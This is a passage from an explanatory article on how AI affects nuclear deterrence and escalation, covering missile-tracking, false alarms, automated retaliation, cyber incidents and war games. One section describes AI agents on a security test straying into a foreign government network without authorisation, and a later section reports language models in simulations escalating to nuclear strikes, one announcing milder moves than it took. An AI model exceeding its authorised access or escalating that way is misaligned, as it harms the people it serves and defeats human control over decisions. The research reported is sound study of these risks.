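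Accuracy also affects whether a leader would be willing to attack. A more accurate warhead can destroy a silo with a smaller explosion, which causes less radioactive fallout. Pimpale, citing Lieber and Press on accuracy, estimates that a future first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The Strategy Bridge's *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War* warns that attacking mobile missiles with conventional weapons could seem even safer and therefore more tempting.

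By contrast, Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can help the side that hides as well as the side that searches. In Lalwani's summary, states could use AI to plan deception well enough to cancel out advances in surveillance. For example, a program could direct hundreds of decoy lorries to imitate the routes, stops and radio messages of real launchers. It could keep adjusting their behaviour until the state's own search program could no longer tell them from the launchers.

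Geist also thinks that some search problems may be too hard even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy is not sure he agrees. But a searcher has to locate all of a state's hidden forces, so the state needs only to leave the searcher in doubt about some of them.

The attacker would struggle to remove that doubt beforehand. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a rival may never practise all its countermeasures in peacetime, so nobody could know how well a tracking program would work against them. In a long conventional war, engineers can retrain their software after each failure, as Ukrainian engineers do, but a nuclear first strike would leave no time for that.

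Winter-Levy and Lalwani rely heavily on this point. They ask whether a president would trust an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, when an error could lead to the loss of several American cities. They also think the United States held back during its nuclear monopoly partly because its leaders expected the public to reject an attack.

Their confidence is weaker if AI advances very fast. Rivals could see a missile defence system or a network of ocean sensors being built and would have years to respond, but they might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing images and signals it already collected. Their forces could then be vulnerable for a time without their knowing. Better analysis alone would not stop a missile or let radar penetrate water, so this danger applies more to mobile launchers than to submarines.

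On present evidence, sensing has improved most at finding mobile launchers, but the defender can still respond cheaply. A successful first strike against Russia or China in the next few years looks very unlikely. North Korea is more vulnerable because it has a smaller arsenal and less territory to hide it in.

### When a state doubts its own forces

A government has to prepare for what its rival might be able to do, and it cannot inspect the rival's tracking software. If it begins to doubt that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate, it may change its forces even if enough would in fact survive.

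Building more weapons is the simplest response. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, increasing the number of launchers from 100 to 200 cuts the chance of losing them all from 37 to 13 per cent. The rival sees only that the number has doubled and may build more weapons itself. According to CNAS, China's nuclear build-up has already turned a contest between two powers into a more volatile one among three. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much fear of American sensors and missile defences contributed to that build-up.

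Dispersal protects launchers but can look like preparation for war. Fetter and Sankaran warn that if satellites detect launchers about to leave their bases, a rival that already expects war may want to attack before they scatter. Faster surveillance makes this worse. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to The Strategy Bridge, American analysts needed many hours or days to assess the Soviet missiles from photographs, and that delay also gave leaders time to think.

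A state can also adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land, so that the warheads hit empty silos. The United States and Russia already have this option, and the Pentagon has reported that China is working towards it. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and detecting it, assessing the alarm and sending an order take up much of that time.

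The drawback is that the alarm may be false. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000 and a very good warning system gives a false alarm once every ten years. Over 1,000 years there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. An AI system that gave a tenth as many false alarms would raise this to about 9 per cent. A real attack is more likely in a severe crisis, which makes the alarm more believable and the decision harder.

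Other precautions could help the weapons survive, but they also make an accident or an unauthorised launch more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving launchers faster, sending fewer radio messages and letting junior officers decide when to fire.

Horowitz expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to take similar risks with AI. A state confident that its submarines will survive can keep warning and launch decisions slow and under human control. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation, and that Russia's interest in Poseidon and uncrewed nuclear bombers may reflect its conventional weakness relative to the United States.

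Horowitz also thinks that autocratic leaders may trust machines more than soldiers who could refuse an order. He says there is too little evidence yet to test his predictions. If he is right, better American sensors could make the United States less safe by pushing weaker rivals towards automatic systems.

### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, wrongly indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and soon afterwards four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

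Petrov later said he did not expect a real American attack to begin with only five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radars showed nothing. A different report was less certain to lead to war than accounts of the incident often suggest, because his superiors would also have seen that the radars found no missiles.

Oko did not use machine learning, but Horowitz uses the incident to show what could go wrong with AI. There have been too few real nuclear attacks to train a warning program on, so engineers would have to use simulated ones. The program could then make a confident mistake in a situation the simulations left out, much as Oko did with the clouds. If the program had been right for years, the officer on duty might be less willing than Petrov to overrule it, or the military might have removed the officer.

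Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. Horowitz cites the 2003 Iraq War, when American Patriot missile crews accepted their system's misidentification of friendly aircraft and shot them down. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when armed forces have begun to use a new technology but expect it to perform better than it does.

Users may trust a machine too little after accidents or disappointments. Horowitz calls this the trust gap and gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to the better breech-loading and repeating rifles available. In nuclear warning, too little trust could lead people to ignore a reliable program that had correctly recognised a false alarm. Leaders who refused to use such a program could also lose the few extra minutes to think that faster detection might give them.

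Horowitz argues that, with experience, people should come to trust a program as much as its performance warrants. Nuclear warning crews get unusually little of that experience, because they see many exercises but no real attacks. He therefore sees some value in officers trusting a program slightly less than its performance warrants, so that they keep questioning it even if it usually works. Petrov's doubts about Oko led him to question its warning in this way.

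### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union also prepared for an attack that killed its leaders before they could respond. According to most accounts, its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", would check for signs of a nuclear attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to officers elsewhere and send up rockets that broadcast the order to fire.

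Accounts disagree about how much of the Soviet Perimeter system was automatic. Winter-Levy describes a system designed to trigger retaliation automatically once it determined that the leadership was dead. In the account Horowitz considers most common, local commanders still receive the authority to launch, so people remain part of the process. He also notes a dispute over whether the Soviet Union fully deployed the system. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but outsiders cannot check what it does.

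This difference affects the risk of accidental war. If officers in a bunker make the final decision, they can hesitate, as Petrov did, although they may be unable to contact anyone who knows more. If the system acts alone, a false reading and a broken communication link could be enough to start a launch, at least if someone had switched the system on during a crisis.

Perimeter could also make leaders more patient. A leader who trusts it has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation will follow even if the warning is true and the capital is destroyed. A rival also has less hope of winning by attacking the command system.

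However, such a system can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Most outsiders learned of it in the early 1990s, partly through the American researcher Bruce Blair. Until then, an American planner could have believed that destroying Moscow's command posts would prevent retaliation, while Soviet officers were relying on a system built to ensure retaliation even if those posts were destroyed.

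## Why a conflict could become harder to limit

Two great powers that can each retaliate after a nuclear attack may still fight a smaller war, and both then need to keep it limited. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea for nearly three years under limits that no treaty set. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post that reprints passages from Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence*, lists the main limits. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb beyond the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. The other side did not attack American bases in Japan, ships at sea or the vital port of Pusan.

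In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how enemies who can hardly talk to each other still arrive at common limits. He compared them to a couple who lose each other in a department store and each go to the most obvious meeting place. He also asked a small group of people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

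Enemies also need obvious stopping places. If an army retreats to a river, both sides can expect it to make a stand there, but no point beyond the river stands out in the same way. "No gas" worked as a rule in the Second World War because it was simple. A rule that allowed a little gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Schelling warned that once enemies break such a rule, they may not find a new one in time to stop the war from widening.

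In Schelling's account, a war stays limited if both sides recognise the same lines, can see whether the other is keeping to them, have time to respond, and control their own forces. He discusses a plan to spare an enemy's cities in order to keep threatening them in another passage from *Arms and Influence*, which appears in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026). He thought the plan would work best if the enemy knew what was happening and still controlled its forces.

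### Less time to decide

Governments were short of time in crises long before computers. Extracts in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) describe how railways and army reserves shaped the crisis of 1914. Mobilisation plans were so complicated that stopping halfway was dangerous, and opponents could not tell preparations from the start of an attack. Russia could have mobilised against Austria alone, but it could not then have switched to full mobilisation if Germany had attacked.

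AI could also rush work that used to be slow, such as choosing targets. Suppose three officers, working separately, each spend eight hours a day checking proposed targets. If their staff proposes 48 targets a day, they can spend an average of 30 minutes on each. If software lets the same staff propose 480, the average falls to three minutes. The officers still approve every strike, but they have only that time to find out whether a radar station also serves the enemy's nuclear forces.

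Automatic responses can remove even the minutes a person would have to decide. Suppose a cyber defence system examines 100 suspicious events a day and wrongly treats one in 10,000 as an attack. If it strikes back by itself, it will hit an innocent party about once every 100 days. If a person reviews each strike first and catches 95 per cent of the errors, this will happen about once every five and a half years. But if that person has learned to trust the system and catches only half, it will happen about once every 200 days. If the innocent party also has an automatic system, it may strike back at once.

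*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* tentatively concludes that more automation and less human decision-making will probably increase the risk of inadvertent escalation. This happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect its opponent to see the act as crossing a line. The paper describes the debate as still largely speculative, because nobody has yet seen how AI affects a real crisis between nuclear powers.

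### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In one well-documented case, programs with different owners reacted to one another in the stock market. The two main American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report in September 2010.

At 2.32 in the afternoon an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts, then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep what they bought. In one period of 14 seconds the high-speed traders exchanged more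 than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell to almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, a drop of about 9 per cent. An automatic safety mechanism at the Chicago exchange that handled the futures stopped trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the futures price steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares still traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

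According to the regulators, the selling program followed its owner's instructions, and the harm came from its effect on other programs, which the owner could not inspect. Some people dispute that this sale was the main cause. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he did not intend to fill.

War would lack some of the safeguards that limit the damage from automated trading. An exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel trades afterwards, but no neutral operator can pause two armies or bring back a sunken ship. Trading programs also interact every day, so their owners can learn from small accidents, while the military programs of two great powers might interact for the first time in a crisis.

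Other differences make a runaway reaction less likely in war than in the market. Missiles and aircraft take minutes or hours to reach a target, and armed forces can require a human order before anyone fires. The comparison fits cyber operations best, because programs can react to each other within seconds and need no new ammunition.

### Software that advises commanders

Even when people give every order, software can affect what they believe about the enemy. In June 2025 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, published an analysis by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of how AI outside nuclear weapons systems could lead to nuclear escalation. Their argument concerns decision-support systems and autonomy in weapons that could threaten nuclear forces.

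Decision-support systems can be descriptive, predictive or prescriptive. A descriptive system organises information, for instance by marking enemy units on a map. A predictive system might estimate that a missile brigade will fire within a day, and a prescriptive one might recommend destroying the brigade before it fires. All three types can push a commander towards escalation. For example, a label that reads "preparing to launch" will alarm an officer more than "has left its base", even if both are based on the same photograph.

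Chernavskikh and Palayer think software is much better at solving puzzles, such as where a missile will land, than at resolving mysteries, such as whether a government will back down. Software can calculate where the missile will land because missiles obey physical laws, but the government's decision depends on its intentions, for which there is much less observable evidence. Software is therefore weakest at judging intentions, and because deterrence depends on those judgements, this is also where a mistake could matter most.

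Users may not notice the weakness, partly because of automation bias. A system that answers fluently in ordinary language can also seem more capable than it is. SIPRI adds that even users who fully understand how a system works may have too little time to check its answer, or may find the data too complicated. SIPRI is therefore mainly concerned that people will stay in charge but lose the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

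The consequences of a mistaken assessment differ by country. Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which would give them more time to discover an error. In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can order a nuclear strike, but China may require a collective decision. Chernavskikh and Palayer recommend several layers of human approval. These would help less if everyone involved relied on the same software, because one error could mislead them all.

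The analysis is based on known faults in AI and on past human behaviour. It includes no example of a crisis in which a decision-support system caused a state to escalate. The next section covers a separate kind of evidence, from experiments in which language models and people play out such crises.

### Rules that slow decisions down

Military commanders have their own reasons to prevent automatic escalation. They want to choose when and where to fight, and a weapon that starts a battle without orders may ruin their plan. They can let software act quickly where an error would do limited harm and require human approval where an error could widen the war. A cyber defence system, for example, could block an intruder by itself but need a senior official's order to damage a computer abroad. Waiting for that order would serve the same purpose as the five-second pause in Chicago.

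According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said that they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements do not cover most of the conventional and cyber operations that might come before nuclear use.

Rules that slow decisions are easiest to follow when waiting carries little risk. Schelling pointed out that if both sides' weapons can survive an attack, both can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait", and each will be calmer because it knows the other can wait too. He thought the worst confrontation was one in which each side expected to win if it struck first and lose if it was slow.

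Combat can also weaken rules that keep humans in control of weapons. Ukraine gave its drones software to steer the last part of their flight because Russian jamming kept cutting pilots off at that point. A great power would face the same pressure if it were losing aircraft because they had to wait for permission over a jammed radio link. Its commanders might gradually give up control even if they still wanted to keep it.

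### A satellite with two jobs

The lines that limit a conflict become less clear when conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, which is a form of entanglement. Schelling's clearest line separates nuclear weapons from all others, but it does not settle what happens when a conventional weapon damages a system that nuclear forces need. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, also counts two other things as entanglement: aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons.

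In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment is most concerned about attacks on command, communication and warning systems. He calls such an attack "incidental" if it is meant to weaken the enemy's conventional operations but also harms nuclear command and control. He thinks these attacks are becoming more likely because conventional and cyber weapons can reach more of the systems, and because the United States, Russia and China all have conventional war plans that include striking them. The United States has also cut back on spare systems since the Cold War to save money, so each loss would do more harm.

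American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear attack but also trigger defences against missiles with conventional warheads, as an article in War on the Rocks explains. Suppose that in a war over Taiwan, Chinese commanders disable one of these satellites so that the defences react later to a conventional missile strike on American airfields in Japan. American officers would see that they had lost part of their nuclear warning system and would have to judge whether a nuclear attack was coming.

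Suppose they had put the chance that China was preparing to use nuclear weapons at 1 per cent. The table shows how the attack should change that estimate for a satellite used only for nuclear warning and for one that serves both purposes. The chances in the first two rows are invented.

| | Nuclear warning only | Both purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the attack if China is preparing nuclear use | 90% | 90% |
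| Chance of the attack if China is fighting only a conventional war | 0.5% | 30% |
| Overall chance that the attack happens | 1.4% | 31% |
| Chance of nuclear preparations, once the attack has happened | 65% | 3% |

An attack on the shared satellite is about 20 times as likely, but it is much weaker evidence of nuclear plans. The greatest danger is that an officer who knows the satellite mainly for its nuclear role will treat a 3 per cent chance as 65 per cent. Acton calls this error "misinterpreted warning". Even 3 per cent is three times the earlier estimate, and the United States now has poorer warning whatever China intended.

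In an earlier article, summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window". If nuclear war followed, the United States would want to destroy some Chinese missiles before launch and intercept others. As it lost satellites and radars, it would become less able to do either. American leaders might then feel pressure to act while they still could, even if they were sure their own weapons would survive.

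The United States has tried to deter non-nuclear attacks on these systems by saying, in its 2018 review of nuclear policy, that it might respond with nuclear weapons. Acton considers the threat disproportionate and fears that rivals will dismiss it as bluster. If they do, they might attack the systems without expecting a nuclear response.

New weapons can turn more warning systems into targets. In 2019, only one of the large American radars that watch for nuclear missiles, the one at Fylingdales in England, was likely to help much in defending against conventional missiles. If Russia or China builds longer-range conventional missiles, other such radars will help defend against them and become worth attacking. If the United States fielded long-range gliding weapons, Russian warning satellites would also gain a role in conventional war.

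AI could make matters worse if a program ranked targets only by their value in the conventional battle. A satellite that guided missile defences would then be near the top of the list, even if it also served nuclear forces. But the same program could warn its users about the satellite's nuclear role, which a tired officer might forget. One of Acton's remedies depends on this kind of information. He proposes making one senior official responsible for ensuring that planners understand how an attack might look to the other side and remember, when their own systems are attacked, that the enemy may have conventional motives.

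Better information helps only if people put it into the AI system beforehand. American planners do not know everything a Chinese satellite is for, and China has reason to conceal some of its purposes. CNAS suggests using AI to make space and cyber systems more resilient, so that an enemy gains less by attacking them. Greater resilience would help even if neither side understood the other's motives.

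### When a cyberattack is hard to recognise

A satellite's owner would notice a missile strike but might miss a cyberattack. Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* points out that a well-designed intrusion can make lost data look like an ordinary fault. Conversely, a government that believes its rival is very skilled may blame that rival when an old component fails, and the technicians responsible for the component have a reason to encourage the suspicion.

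Malicious software can also spread to computers that the attacker never meant to target. A state might attack only a network that manages conventional missiles. But every nuclear-armed state except Britain has some aircraft or missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so the network may be connected to one that manages nuclear forces. The attacker would think it had kept within the limits of the war, while its opponent would find hostile software in a nuclear system.

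A government may also be unsure who attacked it. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, then a White House official, the government assumed that Iraq was responsible. The intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Attribution usually improves with time, but a crisis may force leaders to decide before investigators have finished.

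Fear of such attacks could also weaken a government's control over its own weapons. Acton warns that a state might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear use, in case an enemy hacked them to block an authorised launch. It might also let lower-ranking officers order a launch without electronic communications. Either step would make it harder for national leaders to keep a promise of restraint.

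Schelling thought limits were harder to convey once one side retaliated somewhere other than where the fighting began, because the victim could not easily tell how far the new attacks would go. Cyber retaliation will often hit targets far from the battlefield. If China responded to the sinking of a ship by cutting off power to an American city, Americans would have no boundary, such as a river or border, to help them judge what might come next.

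Past cyber operations have seldom had such results, as the earlier section on hidden cyber capabilities showed. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* draws on this record to argue that digital conflict does not usually lead to escalation. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examined how Chinese and American leaders think about cyber conflict and how their forces prepare for it. It concluded that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis between the two countries "cannot be dismissed". Both conclusions may be right, because the record comes mainly from peacetime and from conflicts between unequal opponents.

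Governments can also adopt rules that slow down decisions about cyber operations. Acton would require the American president to approve any operation that directly affected another country's nuclear forces or their command systems. Planners would have to offer an alternative that affected neither, and experts on the other country's leaders would assess how those leaders might react if they discovered the operation.

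### AI agents that act without authorisation

Presidential approval can limit only the operations that somebody proposes. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, might break into a foreign network without anyone ordering it. For example, an agent told to test a company's defences might follow a connection into a computer that was not part of the test.

A government would find it hard to interpret an intrusion by AI agents from a rival country. Suppose an American company's agents strayed from a test and entered a Chinese ministry's network during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese investigators would see several coordinated intruders operating from the company's computers, and would have little reason to guess that a test had gone wrong.

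Washington might not be able to help at first, because the company might need days to discover that its own agents were responsible. If Beijing asked before then, American officials could honestly deny knowing about the attack, but they would say the same if they had ordered it. According to a War on the Rocks article on cyber accidents, such events are most dangerous when states see an advantage in moving first and are more afraid of doing too little than of doing too much.

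The company could make an innocent explanation more believable by showing investigators what the agents had done. But a government that had ordered an intrusion could use the same explanation as an excuse. A rival would still have good reason to wait, because most intrusions do no immediate physical damage. While it waited, though, it might disconnect important systems or raise its alert level.

### Weapons that could threaten nuclear forces

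SIPRI's analysis also covers conventional weapons that could find or destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Greater autonomy could help drones search for mobile launchers, for example, or help missiles reach command posts. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that in a crisis, the state with these weapons may be bolder about using them, and its rival may feel pressed to fire its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

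They consider the second fear mostly unjustified for large arsenals in the near term. Smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may be in greater danger. But even a mistaken fear can lead a state to widen the conditions under which it would use nuclear weapons, and each added condition is one more that its opponents could misjudge.

According to SIPRI, Ukraine has several times used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and a radar that warns of nuclear attack. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to do so. This counts against the idea that any conventional attack on nuclear forces will set off a nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to think that Ukraine was preparing a nuclear first strike. Moscow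 could not be so sure if the United States launched similar drones.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Autonomous vehicles may also make some clashes easier to contain. In April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew of 24 for 11 days while the two governments argued over an apology. In December 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. China returned it five days later, and the dispute attracted far less attention. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump said that a person aboard would have made a big difference.

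These cases suggest that leaders find it easier to hold back when nobody has died. They may also send uncrewed vehicles to places where they would not risk a crew, and their opponents may be more willing to shoot at them. A rule against firing on each other's aircraft could then shrink to cover only crewed aircraft. That would still be a clear line of the kind Schelling had in mind, but only if the side that fires can tell whether anyone is aboard.

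When a drone is destroyed, its mission may matter more than its price. If China destroyed an American underwater drone that was measuring sea temperature, the United States could buy another. But if the drone had been following a Chinese missile submarine, China would have found evidence that its ability to retaliate was in danger, and the lack of a crew would not make that less alarming.

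## What war games and experiments show

The collision near Hainan in 2001 and the drone seizure of 2016 differed in many ways besides whether anyone was aboard, so comparing them cannot show how much the crew mattered. An experiment can change that one detail and keep the rest of the crisis the same. In a war game, people play national leaders and decide what to do as an invented crisis develops. In a survey experiment, they read about a crisis and say how they would respond. If the organisers randomly give some participants a version with a drone and others a version with a crewed aircraft, a large difference between the two groups' responses is probably due to whether the aircraft had a crew.

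War games and experiments show how people or AI models choose under a given set of rules, not how often wars occur. Comparisons between versions of a game are more reliable than the totals from any one version. If 20 per cent of teams attack in one version and 10 per cent in another, whatever changed between the versions seems to matter, but this does not mean that one real government in five would attack. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that there has never been a nuclear war between states to check the results against. They think the reasons players give afterwards are often as useful as their choices.

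### Games and surveys with people

For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which national security professionals faced a crisis after an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. He varied whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew. Those who lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a survey experiment produced a similar result. But milder responses do not guarantee fewer clashes, because opponents may shoot down drones more often. If losing a drone were a quarter as likely to lead to a counterstrike as losing a crewed aircraft, but opponents shot down drones five times as often, there would be 25 per cent more counterstrikes.

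In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider presented members of the American public with attacks that had similar effects but used different means: a cyber operation, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought it had done comparable damage. This fits the peacetime record, in which states have seldom answered cyberattacks with military force. It is weaker evidence of how a government would respond to an intrusion that it takes for the first step of a nuclear attack.

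*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, used war games to study that more dangerous kind of intrusion. The 580 players included military officers, officials and academics from around the world. The games varied whether a team could break into its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system had a similar weakness. Many teams that could break in did so. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that in one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

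Schneider and her colleagues found that teams that feared for their own systems did not immediately rush to strike first, though the vulnerability did encourage players to hand launch authority to junior officers or machines. They concluded that the greater danger was overconfidence in the ability to disable a rival's system, which encouraged attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay had expected something similar from theory. However, players had to take the organisers' word that the cyber weapon existed, whereas a real leader might have advisers who doubted that it would work.

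Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether an automated launch system makes a nuclear threat more believable. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament that October. All of them read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version the warning did not mention nuclear weapons. In the others Putin threatened to respond by launching at least one, either by his own decision or through an AI system that would fire automatically.

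In the 2023 survey, 35 per cent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning. After an explicit threat, 56 per cent thought so, and support for using missiles and strike aircraft anyway fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the system was automatic than when Putin kept control. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing his line when the system was automatic (20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent).

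In that survey, respondents read an explicit statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later two surveys omitted it. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for automation's advantage across the three surveys "somewhat inconsistent". The public expected more accidental launches from an automated system, but the members of Parliament did not.

Any advantage would also depend on the opponent knowing that the system was active. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, also increased public support for higher military spending, so a leader who won one crisis by making such a threat might face a better-armed opponent in the next.

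Members of the public do not order military operations, but in experiments they often react much as officials do. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a comparison of 162 pairs of results in which the two groups reacted in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time. Other studies have found larger differences on nuclear questions, so the small survey of members of Parliament is an important check on the results from the public.

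### Language models as national leaders

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can play far more games than people can. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented nations. According to a policy brief from Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers. Such training may therefore encourage restraint, though one model is weak evidence.

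Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave teams of 214 national security experts in total a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and had AI models simulate the same teams. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that models may be poor stand-ins for particular leaders.

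*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports longer games between three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

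All but one of the games included a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a limited strike on a military target. The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat to destroy cities, or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides across the games, counting both when it played itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice by accident, because Payne's program sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by up to three steps and showed the change only to the side that had chosen the action.

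Nuclear pressure rarely made an opponent back down. The other side reduced its level of escalation 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear signal, threat or strike, and 18 per cent of the time after an actual strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne calling the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

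GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without an announced deadline, it used nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used them in every game and won six of eight. In one game with a deadline, it spent the first 18 turns mostly announcing strong actions and taking weaker ones. On turn 19 it chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack based on the earlier pattern.

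An opponent's past behaviour was therefore a useful guide until the situation changed, which gives some support to the worry that AI could make a rival harder to predict. But the scenarios with deadlines also contained other pressures, such as a threat to the government's survival, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate their effects from those of the deadlines. The sample is also small, so a model that won six of eight games could plausibly have a true winning rate anywhere between about 35 and 97 per cent.

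The scoring probably encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would nearly always have lost territory. A threat to destroy cities also scored no higher than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a tactical weapon, so the rules rewarded being the first to use one. The models did not see the numbers behind the options, but they could see who was gaining territory. Some prompts also encouraged escalation, including one in which both players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate.

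Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 played by the same rules but behaved quite differently. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

Rivera and colleagues saw older models escalate suddenly, whereas the newer models Payne tested had recognisable styles and gave coherent reasons for their actions. The newer models also used nuclear weapons far more often, but this may be because the two studies had different rules.

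### The same model under different rules

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked much simpler questions, and far more of them. The team, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country had the leading role. They gave every version five times to each of eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

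The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended only a threat. No model recommended nuclear use more than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. A model's restraint on one subject did not reliably predict its answers on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model that most often recommended no escalation, but it also refused to cooperate with arms control agreements 69 per cent of the time.

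How often the models chose a nuclear option depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording of the prompt. On average, they chose one in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

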